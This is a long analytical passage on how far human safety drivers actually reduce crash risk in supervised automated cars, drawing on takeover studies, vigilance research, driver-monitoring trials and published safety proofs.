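Two people can also fail for the same reason. They may be distracted by talking to each other, or each may relax because the other is watching. Similarly, an emergency brake that uses the same camera as the driving software can fail to detect the same motorcycle.

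An estimate of q accounts for causes of failure shared by the automation and its supervisor only if it is based on the hazards the automation actually produces. An analyst who measures q with alert drivers in clear weather, then multiplies it by a hazard rate that includes fog, is in effect assuming that the automation and the supervisor fail independently.

### Interventions that cause crashes

The model so far ignores crashes that the supervisor causes. A driver might brake hard for a shadow when a lorry is close behind, or grab the wheel and swerve out of a lane that the car was following correctly. An extra term accounts for these:

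crash rate = λq + μh

Here μ is the number of unneeded or wrong interventions per mile, and h is the probability that one of them causes a crash. A failed response to a real hazard already counts towards q.

Efforts to lower q can raise μ. Suppose the imaginary car's supervisor intervenes needlessly once every 2,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of these interventions causes a crash. With q at 0.001, the total is one crash per 667,000 miles, which still meets the benchmark. The employer then tells the supervisor to take over at the slightest doubt. The supervisor now misses half as many hazards but intervenes needlessly once every 500 miles. The crash rate rises to one per 400,000 miles, and the car fails the benchmark.

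Google's records give some indication of how common unneeded interventions are. Fortune (2016) reports that drivers took control for safety reasons 69 times and that, according to Google's simulator, 13 of these takeovers prevented a contact. The other 56, about four-fifths of the total, averaged one per 7,600 miles. According to Google's report, as quoted by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, these still exposed behaviour that could cause contacts elsewhere, such as problems perceiving traffic lights or yielding to pedestrians. They were therefore useful to the developer and reasonable at the time, even if the car would have avoided a collision without them.

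*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses the same kind of simulation for more than 6.1 million miles of driving. It counts both actual contacts and simulated contacts that would have happened if the trained operator had not disengaged the automation. This is a sensible way to separate needed from unneeded interventions, but its accuracy depends on how well the simulator predicts what the car and the people around it would have done. It also leaves h unknown, since a takeover that prevented nothing may have been harmless.

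Ren and colleagues, who trained a driving model on human takeovers, warn that drivers may intervene too late or unnecessarily, so software that copies them can learn to respond late or abandon manoeuvres that were fine. Imitating the takeovers directly raised the model's success rate in reconstructed traffic scenes from 70.87% to 75.30%. Their own method, which can replace the recorded path with an earlier version of the driver's correction or a variant of the model's plan, raised it to 81.60%. The larger gain is consistent with the original corrections often being imperfect, but it doesn't measure how often they were, because the method also gave the model more alternatives to learn from.

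In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience in remote robot operation supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. The human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so at least three in ten corrections did not improve on the robot's action. The participants were judging progress on a task rather than avoiding collisions, and a driver braking for a pedestrian probably does better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that μ is zero.

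### Small error rates as a premise in published proofs

Some researchers who train driving software explicitly assume a reliable human as a premise in a mathematical proof. Their program learns to drive in a simulator while a human watches and takes over when it is about to do something dangerous. The proof sets an upper limit on how much danger the program and human together can get into.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, prove that

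V ≤ [ε + κ + γε²K′/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

V is the expected number of unsafe steps, with later steps counting for less. The human's own actions are unsafe with probability at most ε, and κ is an upper limit on how often the human lets the program's unsafe actions through. K′ measures how much freedom the human gives the program. γ determines how quickly later steps lose weight, and was 0.99 in the experiments.

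The proof assumes that ε and κ are small in every state, so it makes no allowance for difficult hazards or a tired supervisor. It also includes no hazard rate. This makes the result general, because it is meant to hold however badly the program drives, but all of the protection then comes from the assumed quality of the human. (The formula defines κ as the size of the set of unsafe actions that the human would accept. Treating this as a limit on probability requires a further condition, that the program doesn't concentrate its choices too heavily on a few actions, which the proof leaves unstated.)

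With K′ at 1, raising both ε and κ from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the limit about fourteenfold, from about 0.21 to about 3.0 unsafe steps. The limit also mainly covers only about 10 seconds of driving, because training ran at 10 steps per second (30,000 steps in about 50 minutes) and, with γ at 0.99, most of the weight falls on roughly the next 100 steps. For the theorem to guarantee no more than one unsafe step per million miles at 60 miles per hour, ε and κ together would have to be below about two in a billion per step. This worst-case limit can be far above the true rate, but it does not support a hazard reduction factor of 1,000 on the road.

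In the experiments, the human expert kept their hands on the steering wheel and was driving for 27% of the steps. Each training run still had about 30 safety violations, counting each collision with a vehicle or obstacle as one. Li and colleagues compare this with about 2,768 for the strongest unsupervised method and call the difference two orders of magnitude, but the unsupervised program trained for much longer, a million steps. Per thousand steps, there were about 1.0 violations with the human and 2.8 without, less than a threefold difference. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the human, because the unsupervised average includes a long period after the program had learned to avoid most collisions.

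An earlier version of the theorem had a premise that was easier to check. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) used another program as the guardian, which overrode the learner whenever it assigned the learner's action too low a probability. Researchers can estimate such a program's error rate by running it many times. Replacing the program with a person added the assumption that the person notices when to intervene, and made both error rates much harder to measure.

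In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) make the same two assumptions about a human mentor. For their experiments, they required the human expert to fail no more than once. This requirement is reasonable for keeping a training study close to its premises, but it makes the expert's reliability a condition of the experiment rather than a finding. They also note that long periods of supervision can exhaust the mentor.

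Li and colleagues designed their training method for an imperfect human, which is quite different from what the proof assumes about the same person. They found that interventions often came late, after the program had begun to correct itself, so a good action could be penalised. When they penalised every intervention equally, the car learned not to move at all, so they adopted a penalty that depends on how far the program's action differs from the human's.

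Later work is more cautious about human reliability. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) points out that average drivers in the field can't be expected to intervene consistently. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) says continuous oversight places heavy demands on operators. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method called RLIF relaxes the assumption that human corrections are nearly optimal. It treats the start of an intervention as a sign that something went wrong, without assuming that the human's next action was right.

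These theorems describe what would follow if the human were reliable, and nobody presents them as evidence that ordinary drivers are. It would be a mistake to cite their conclusion as a safety guarantee without checking that the human is reliable.

### A model with imperfect safeguards

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, by Popov, Strigini and colleagues, doesn't assume that any safeguard stays reliable in all conditions. It uses "road hazards" to mean events outside the car, such as a vehicle braking ahead, whether or not the automation handles them. The simulated car moves between eight states, depending on whether it is at an intersection, how fast it is going, and whether it needs to brake. When it needs to brake, its perception may detect the problem in time or late, and its driving policy may then respond badly. The policy's failure rate includes failures of the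 safety monitors, automatic mechanisms meant to interrupt a developing accident.

An analyst could add a human supervisor in the same way and assign a higher probability of a miss when detection is late. Popov and colleagues estimated some inputs from recordings of real traffic and varied others to see which changed the result.

The effect of a perception failure depended on the vehicle's speed and where the failure happened. At high speed, failures between intersections added more to the risk of a serious accident than equally probable failures at intersections. At low speed, where only minor accidents are possible in the model, failures at intersections mattered more. These differences would not have been visible in a single average failure rate.

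In some experiments, the policy was 100 to 1,000 times more likely to fail after a late detection than after a timely one, yet this had a negligible effect on the total risk because at most one detection in 10,000 was late. The effect of a high miss probability for some hazards therefore depends on how common those hazards are. But the rarity of late detections was also an assumption, and Popov and colleagues say that even perception failure rates of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 are probably very optimistic. If the car detected one hazard in 100 late, and the policy was 100 times more likely to fail on those, late detections would cause roughly half of the accidents.

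How to estimate the required inputs reliably is still an open question. The model can't supply a value for q, but this kind of analysis can show whether the conclusion depends on getting q right.

### When an estimate is good enough

A defender of the simple product could reply that every risk model relies on estimates, such as how often brakes fail or how often drivers meet ice, and nobody considers those models worthless. Giving the supervisor no credit is also an estimate, with q set to 1, and it is clearly wrong for an attentive safety driver. If Google's simulator was accurate, Google's safety drivers prevented 13 contacts that a model with q = 1 would have counted as collisions.

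This is a good reply when the assumed factor is modest and the car has some margin over the benchmark. At Google's 2015 hazard rate, a factor of 10 gives one crash per 740,000 miles. The car would still meet the benchmark if the true factor were 7, and a few dozen observed hazards could show whether supervisors were doing much worse than that.

The objection still applies when the factor is large, there is little data, and the result barely meets the benchmark. The imaginary car has all three problems. It needs a factor of at least 500, and even with no misses, it would take about 3,000 observed hazards to be 95% confident that q is below 0.001. For the car to pass even if q were ten times higher than assumed, the automation could produce at most one hazard per 5,000 miles, a fifth of its current rate.

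## Does supervision weaken as the automation improves?

Koopman and Osyk argue that people get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer, so better software may not be enough to make the imaginary car acceptable with an ordinary supervisor. Halving the hazard rate halves the crash rate only if the supervisor keeps missing the same share of hazards. Koopman and Osyk doubt that the share stays the same, and they argue that a car with better software can be no safer under supervision than its predecessor, and for a while may be more dangerous.

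### The valley of degraded supervision

Koopman and Osyk's safety case for road testing requires, among other things, that the automation fail in a way that people can supervise. This depends on both how it fails and how often. They divide failure rates into five regions, from frequent failures to almost none.

The least reliable prototypes would run off the road every few seconds if nobody intervened. Nobody should test such a car in public, so the risk assessment excludes it. If a car works most of the time but is still likely to fail within the next few seconds or minutes, the supervisor expects trouble and tends to stay ready for it. The main risks are then a badly chosen or badly executed response and, eventually, fatigue.

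When failures are infrequent but still common enough to be dangerous, the supervisor may lose focus and respond late or wrongly. Koopman and Osyk call this region the "valley of degraded supervision" and think it may be the hardest one for road testing. In the next region, failures are very rare and the car detects most of them itself. If it gives enough warning, even a fairly disengaged driver may cope, which is roughly the idea behind Level 3. In the last region, the automation is believed to essentially never fail, and the supervisor is there in case that belief is wrong. It is hard to know how to evaluate that supervisor.

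Koopman has illustrated the argument with two sets of hypothetical curves, one for supervisors whose performance holds up fairly well and one for supervisors whose performance deteriorates more. In the second set, there is a range of failure rates where the test car is less safe than a conventional car with a human driver. The curves show how such a range could arise, but a developer can't use them to find out whether a particular test programme has one, where it begins, or how much less safe the car is within it.

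Koopman and Osyk recommend stricter checks on supervisors' alertness and continued training as the automation goes from immature to moderately mature. They also recommend revisiting the safety argument during this period.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper on industrial control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, including monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators who rarely control a process by hand lose the skill to do it. She suggested that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She did not test these claims by experiment in the paper.

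### When better automation still helps

The crash rate can fall even if supervision gets worse. Suppose that the miss probability grows as a power of the hazard rate:

q ∝ λ^(−a)

so that

crash rate = λ × q ∝ λ^(1 − a)

The exponent a describes how quickly supervision weakens as the automation improves. If a is 0, the supervisor is unaffected. If it is between 0 and 1, the supervisor gets worse but the crash rate still falls. At 1, the two changes cancel out and the crash rate stays the same. Above 1, each improvement to the software makes the supervised car more dangerous.

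For example, a car might improve from one hazard per 100 miles to one per 1,000. Before the improvement, the supervisor misses 1% of hazards (q = 0.01), so the car crashes once every 10,000 miles. If the improvement raises q to 0.05, the crash rate halves to one per 20,000 miles. If it raises q to 0.2, the crash rate doubles to one per 5,000 miles. At q = 0.1, the crash rate stays the same. The table continues both cases until q reaches 1, when the supervisor catches nothing.

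| Miles per hazard | q, rising fivefold per step | Miles per crash | q, rising twentyfold per step | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 40,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |

With the twentyfold rise, the crash rate peaks at about one hazard per 3,400 miles, where q first reaches 1. At that point, the car crashes almost three times as often as it did when it produced a hazard every 100 miles. After that, the supervisor catches no hazards, so the crash rate falls in proportion to the hazard rate. A real supervisor would presumably keep catching some, so this version probably overstates the depth of the valley.

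The exponent can be close to 1 even if the supervisor's attention never changes. In an earlier example, the supervisor missed 20% of the most difficult tenth of hazards and 0.1% of the rest, so the average q was about 0.021. If the developer fixes all the easy hazards, the hazard rate falls tenfold, but the average q rises to 0.2 because only the difficult hazards remain. The crash rate barely changes, from about one every 48,000 miles to one every 50,000. Fixing the difficult tenth instead would cut the hazard rate by only 10% but the crash rate by about 96%.

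A developer who measures q on an early prototype and applies it to a later one therefore assumes that a is 0, for both the supervisor's attention and the mix of hazards. To check this assumption, a researcher would need to give comparable supervisors two versions of the same automation, one with many more hazards than the other, and compare the miss rates. Most research on attention instead examines how it changes over a single drive or several weeks.

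### Attention during a single drive

The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying radar operators in the 1940s. In his best-known experiments, people watched a clock hand for occasional irregular jumps and detected fewer as the session went on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of research on partially automated driving, reports that most of the decline in such tasks happens in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. If supervising a car follows the same pattern, a safety driver spends most of a long shift at the lower level, and a ten-minute test will overstate how well they supervise over the whole shift.

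*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), by Eric Greenlee and colleagues, tested for the same effect in a simulated automated car. As participants watched the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive, their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed. In a follow-up experiment by researchers at Texas Tech and Rice, drivers' ability to respond to hazards the car couldn't detect fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019). Greenlee says in Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) that the research clearly shows drivers are not staying alert and that the problem gets worse over time.

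A 21% drop in the share of hazards caught increases q by a larger factor the better the supervisor was to begin with. If the supervisor initially catches 90% of hazards, q rises from 0.1 to about 0.3, a threefold increase. If they catch 99%, q rises from 0.01 to about 0.22, and if they catch 99.9%, it rises roughly 200-fold. These figures are illustrations, since 21% was the largest decline in one experiment and a better supervisor might lose less. But they show that a seemingly moderate decline in the share of hazards caught can remove nearly all of a large hazard reduction factor.

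The experiments probably present hazards much more often than a customer would meet them. One 40-minute study in McWilliams and Ward's review had 15 critical events, or one every two or three minutes. Nine of the 20 papers they list had at least one experiment with a single event, which avoids training participants to expect trouble but gives only one response per person. Only two of the papers studied drivers on real roads. The review left out experiments that required or allowed other activities, so it covers drivers who had nothing to do but watch.

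*Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes similar evidence from a study of production cars. The vigilance of people driving a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac declined more at Level 2 than in manual driving, and the size of the decline varied significantly between cars. The design of a system therefore seems to affect how well people can supervise it, so it is risky to apply one car's value of q to another.

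Researchers give somewhat different accounts of the cause. McWilliams and Ward emphasise underload, where people have so little to do that their arousal drops or their minds wander. They report that drivers often rate their workload as lower after automated drives. But participants in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* found the monitoring demanding and stressful. Both accounts may be right, since it takes effort to keep watching a scene where nothing happens. The best remedy may depend on the cause. A rest might restore a driver worn out by monitoring, whereas a driver with too little to do might benefit more from an extra driving-related task.

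### Attention over weeks of use

Over many drives, a supervisor can also start checking the automation less because it has seldom failed, which is called automation complacency. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the laboratory research in 2010 and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with monitoring for the operator's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice didn't remove it. Trust is one plausible reason, since drivers who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it in a simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026).

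Using a phone is an obvious competing task, and field trials show that drivers take up such tasks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, studied drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. They were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

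Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, 2025) applied the same analysis to 29 people, each of whom had a Volvo for four weeks. Two groups of ten were more likely to be distracted or drive hands-free in the second two weeks than in the first. The remaining nine were highly distracted from the start. While using Pilot Assist, this group spent more than 30% of the time on other activities, such as eating or using a phone, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

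This trial comes close to the comparison needed to estimate a, because the Volvos received software updates between groups. The second group had better lane centring than the first, and the highly distracted group also had revised attention reminders. The trial doesn't establish that better automation made people careless, because the researchers had also changed their recruitment and enrolled only people who drove a lot on highways, where the system works best. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said they couldn't be sure that the differences between groups had anything to do with the software.

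A distraction rate of 30% also doesn't mean that q is 0.3. A driver eating a sandwich may still see the lorry ahead braking, and may have waited for an empty stretch of road before unwrapping it, and some drivers who aren't distracted will miss a hazard. All 29 people had the car for only a month, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what owners do after several years.

Employees may become complacent too, although the evidence is thin. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, seven people in Sydney took turns as safety drivers, for a total of 25 laps. The researchers used a camera and the car's sensors to compare the direction of each person's head with the positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. At a busy T-junction, they classified attention as low on 10 of the laps, and report that it gradually declined as participants became used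 to the technology. But someone who has passed the same junction several times may need to look around less.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* studied 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Immediately after they engaged Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, they looked down and towards the centre of the dashboard more often, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, most simulator drivers responded early to hazards when driving themselves but were more reactive when supervising the automation.

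An immediate change of this kind worsens q but not necessarily a. If drivers relax by a fixed amount whenever the automation is on, however good it is, then q is high but roughly constant. Every reduction in the hazard rate still reduces the crash rate in proportion. The valley occurs only if drivers relax further as failures become rarer.

### Evidence that drivers stay vigilant

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reached a much more favourable conclusion about Tesla drivers in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They examined video and vehicle data from 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations", which could in theory have led to a crash. Several people reviewed each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time. They judged the driver to be "functionally vigilant" in every case, a term that covers both noticing critical signals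 and knowing when to drive manually instead of supervising.

If all of those situations were hazards, zero misses would put q below about 0.00034 with 95% confidence. That means a hazard reduction factor of nearly 3,000 or more, which would support an assumed factor of 1,000.

However, in most of these situations the driver took over before the difficulty arose, perhaps on seeing roadworks ahead. Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary for the technology site Slashdot, gives a slightly lower count of 8,682 and reports that 90.6% of responses were anticipatory in this way. This is good supervision, but nobody knows how often Autopilot would have coped. Only 4.5% of responses, or about 390, were prompt reactions to something already happening. Even if all 390 involved true hazards, zero misses would show only that q is probably below 0.008, which corresponds to a factor of about 130.

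The researchers' method of selecting events also favours a low miss rate. They started from disengagements, so the sample would leave out any case in which the driver never noticed a problem and never took over. A missed hazard could still have shown up as a crash, and the data contained none. But the drivers covered only about 112,500 miles with Autopilot on, and a crash-free record of that length is compatible with a crash rate as high as one per 37,500 miles.

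The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, by the journalist Edward Niedermeyer, questions whether the study's drivers were typical. Some drove cars owned by MIT, which had checked their criminal and driving records and given them more training than customers usually receive. Others were Tesla owners recruited partly through online forums, and Niedermeyer suspects that they wanted Autopilot to look safe. He discloses a history of conflict with Fridman and credits the MIT team with acknowledging several of the study's limits, including that problems might emerge over longer periods.

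The cameras may also have influenced the drivers. Someone who claimed to have taken part wrote on Slashdot that he remembered the cameras perhaps 1% of the time and paid extra attention when he did. He had also learned where Autopilot struggled, such as just over the crest of a hill. If his account is typical, being watched mattered less than knowing the system's weaknesses.

Drivers had plenty of chances to learn those weaknesses. The MIT figures imply that they met a tricky situation at least once every 13 miles or so with Autopilot on. According to Rei, the researchers suggested that these situations were common enough to keep drivers from trusting the system too much, and that drivers might therefore supervise less well as it improved. By contrast, McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of a more advanced car that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles.

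The MIT result is therefore compatible with Koopman and Osyk's argument, because the drivers were supervising cars with frequent problems, and Koopman and Osyk expect people to do that well. The cars were also old even by 2019 standards, with fewer than a quarter running the second generation of Tesla's Autopilot hardware, so the study can't show whether drivers stayed as vigilant once the software improved.

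In remarks quoted by The Drive, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that serious accidents almost always involve an experienced user, and he blamed complacency rather than ignorance of what Autopilot can do. His observation is only suggestive, because experienced users presumably drive most of the Autopilot miles and would have most of the crashes even if they were as careful as beginners.

Newer data cover many more cars. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. They examined 6,206 in detail, after excluding planned manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, so many drivers were evidently watching the road.

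Wang and Zhou also fitted a model of human braking to the drivers' behaviour after takeovers, then applied it to periods when the assistance system was following another car. Drivers were more likely to take over when their car was closing in on the car ahead faster than the model predicted a human would allow. This suggests that supervisors notice when the automation behaves worse than they would. But Wang and Zhou, like the MIT team, studied takeovers that happened, so their results don't show how many hazards drivers missed. Even drivers who notice a problem may not prevent a crash, because they need time to respond.

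The evidence that a is positive is therefore mostly indirect. Attention declines during a drive and often over weeks of use, and the best record of vigilance comes from a system that frequently reminded drivers of its limits. To cancel out the benefit of better software, q would have to grow tenfold when hazards become ten times rarer, and none of this evidence shows that it does. But the assumption that q stays constant is no better supported, and it is more optimistic.

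### Driver monitoring systems

Developers can install devices that detect when a driver's attention fades and warn the driver. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the main kinds. Some steering wheels sense turning force or the touch of a hand, and some cars have cameras that track the driver's eyes or head. When the system classifies the driver as disengaged, it issues a reminder, usually followed by stronger alerts if the driver doesn't respond. Some cars eventually slow down and lock the driver out of the automation.

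Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel. If a driver ignored the first message, a grey icon and a flashing blue light, the car showed red icons and made increasingly insistent sounds. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed to a stop and Autopilot could not be re-engaged for the rest of the trip.

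The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, about one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough. Drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated because the driver was too slow. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

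Over the month, escalations per 1,000 miles fell by 64%, while initial reminders rose by 26%. The number of escalations alone would make the system look more successful than it was, because drivers also spent more of the time around the alerts looking away from the road, with both hands off the wheel or doing something else. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the system became annoying, and what they had to do to reset it.

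The effect on q is therefore uncertain. Suppose that a driver looks away 20% of the time, and a quarter of that time is spent in long lapses that trigger a warning. If the warnings ended all the long lapses and changed nothing else, the driver would still look away 15% of the time. If the driver also learned to glance away briefly more often, the total could return to 20% or go higher. Short lapses are probably less dangerous than long ones, but IIHS points out that they can become so frequent that the attention between them has little value.

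Mueller and colleagues conclude that since drivers adapted so readily to the safeguards they had, better safeguards could teach them better habits. A camera that tracks the eyes is harder to defeat by nudging the wheel, and it could detect long glances down from the road like those of the safety operator before Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. If a safety driver keeps looking away, a manager could also see this in the recordings and retrain or replace them.

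Cameras also have limits. The Sydney system tracks the driver's head but not the eyes, and does not detect fatigue. It counts an object as observed if the driver's head points at or nearly at it, even though the driver may be looking at something else. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* summarises a study of four algorithms that used glances and vehicle data to detect distraction. They were correct only about 50% of the time when the driver was not distracted, and the accuracy of one fell to 30% under high distraction. Finished products may well do better, but a developer who claims a lower q because of a monitoring system has to account for the system's errors.

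A camera can miss a driver's distraction when the driver is looking at the road but thinking about work. McWilliams and Ward report that drivers say their minds wander more with partial automation than in manual driving. Mueller and colleagues note that no technology on the market can tell what a driver is thinking, but researchers are trying to infer distraction from eye movements. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025) recorded 29 simulator drivers with and without a mentally distracting task, and varied the traffic and the use of adaptive cruise control. These controls are necessary because traffic and automation may change a driver's gaze even when the driver is concentrating.

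## Can an attentive person intervene in time?

A supervisor who watches the road constantly can still fail to prevent a crash, because the car may hit something before they realize that the automation won't avoid it. Even a perfectly attentive person therefore has a miss probability above zero, and for some hazards it is close to 1.

### The time budget

The time available runs from the first visible sign of the error to the last moment at which braking or steering would still prevent the crash. The supervisor uses it to notice the sign, understand that the automation is not going to respond, decide what to do, and start doing it:

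spare time = time available − (notice + understand + decide + act)

If the result is negative, the supervisor is too late.

A car at 45 mph covers about 20 metres a second. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, stops it in 25 metres. Suppose the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary car 60 metres away, and the automation neither brakes nor warns the driver. The car would hit the obstacle in three seconds, but the driver has to brake within 1.75 seconds, while 25 metres remain. In a second case, the driver is reading when the automation issues a takeover request, 10 seconds before the car would reach the same obstacle. The driver's times in the table are invented.

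| | Silent failure | Takeover request |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the obstacle at the first sign | 60 m | 200 m |
| Time until hard braking must begin | 1.75 s | 8.75 s |
| Notice | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| Understand | 0.5 s | 3 s |
| Decide | 0.25 s | 1 s |
| Act | 0.3 s | 1.5 s |
| Spare time | 0.2 s | 2.25 s |

After the silent failure, the driver has a fifth of a second to spare. If they wait one more second to see whether the car will brake, the car hits the obstacle at about 36 mph. On a wet road, where the car might slow at only 5 metres per second squared, stopping takes 40 metres and the driver has only one second to start braking, so even the driver who didn't hesitate is too late. The driver who received a takeover request could hesitate for a second and still stop in time on a wet or dry road.

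### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues staged a silent failure very similar to the one in the table. The 106 participants, Volvo employees who didn't work on developing automated driving, each sat at the wheel of a car that drove itself behind a robot-controlled vehicle on a test track. After 30 minutes, the leading vehicle swerved out of the lane to reveal either a stationary balloon car or a full rubbish bag. In the first of three experiments, the test car braked by itself. In the other two, it neither braked nor warned the driver, and 21 of the 76 participants (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

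Given the sample size, the true rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%, which corresponds to a hazard reduction factor of about 3 to 5.

Sixteen of the drivers had read a short manual on the car's limits and their duty to supervise, and 31% of them crashed. The other 60 had received classroom training about a week before the drive, which stated explicitly that the car would not brake for certain obstacles, and 27% of them crashed. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road, and 30 of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to.

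Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 76 drives second by second in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. The cars were travelling at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). Drivers could first see the object from a crest 11 seconds away, but the leading vehicle then hid it until about three seconds (60 metres) remained. In the larger experiment, the median driver visibly reacted to something unexpected about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but started steering only 1.3 to 1.6 seconds before it. Every driver who avoided the object had started steering with at least one second left, and the median driver started only roughly half a second earlier than that. Of those who crashed, about a third never put a hand on the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked.

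The drivers therefore spent most of the available time understanding and deciding. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch in expectations, since the drivers saw the object but thought the car would deal with it. One participant described being about to steer and then holding back for that reason.

The drivers' trust ratings fit this explanation. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the automation to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. High-trust drivers started steering a median of 1.10 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.91 seconds for low-trust drivers. At 45 mph, that difference is about 16 metres of road. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that someone who expects the car to act will let an obstacle loom larger before treating it as a problem.

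The drivers gave these ratings after the event, so the collision may have influenced their answers. The objects were also soft, and some participants remarked that a collision on a test track probably wouldn't be dangerous. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. A driver approaching a real lorry has a much stronger reason to act, so 28% may be too high for the same hazard on a public road. On the other hand, these drivers had seen only half an hour of good performance, whereas a customer may have seen months of it.

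Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either avoid relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the system only assists an active driver. Their experiment shows that an attentive, trained supervisor can miss far more than one in 1,000 hazards of a particular kind, though it doesn't give a value of q for all hazards.

### How long a takeover takes

Pipkorn and colleagues expect that drivers would have responded earlier with a warning, because it would have prompted them to start judging the danger for themselves. Most research on such warnings measures takeover time, the interval between the request to take over (or the critical event, if there is no request) and the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

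Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined results from 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation was 1.45 seconds, which measures variation among these averages, not among individual drivers.

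Takeover times vary partly because experiments gave people different amounts of time to respond. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found an average of 1.14 seconds in experiments that allowed three seconds, and 3.04 seconds in those that allowed seven. A faster takeover isn't necessarily a better one. Drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their position, and some experiments found severe braking or steering when drivers had little time.

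Other differences are more worrying for estimates of q. Holding a device such as a phone added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, during which a car at 45 mph travels 27 metres. Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Most of the experiments tested each person more than once, so their averages probably understate how long a car owner would take after months without a takeover request. Age had no consistent effect.

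The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, who are the most likely to crash. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Drivers can respond more slowly in simulators because nothing is at stake, and Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite a study in which people responded faster on the road (*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*).

Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on unusually slow responses rather than on the average. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. A takeover request 10 seconds before the obstacle leaves 8.75 seconds before hard braking must begin, and about one driver in 170 would take longer than that. If the request came seven seconds ahead, about one in 23 would respond too late, although real drivers would probably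 respond faster with less time. The hazard reduction factor can therefore be well below 1,000 even when the average takeover time is much shorter than the time available. This distribution may not apply to drivers who have fallen asleep.

UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* summarises a study that estimated collision probabilities as well as reaction times. Camila Correa-Jullian, a risk researcher at UCLA, led the simulator experiments, in which 72 people supervised a Level 3 system. The scenarios varied in traffic complexity and in whether the driver got a warning. The collision probability was 6% with timely warnings and as high as 52% without them. If q took these values, the hazard reduction factor would be about 17 with timely warnings and as low as about 2 without them.

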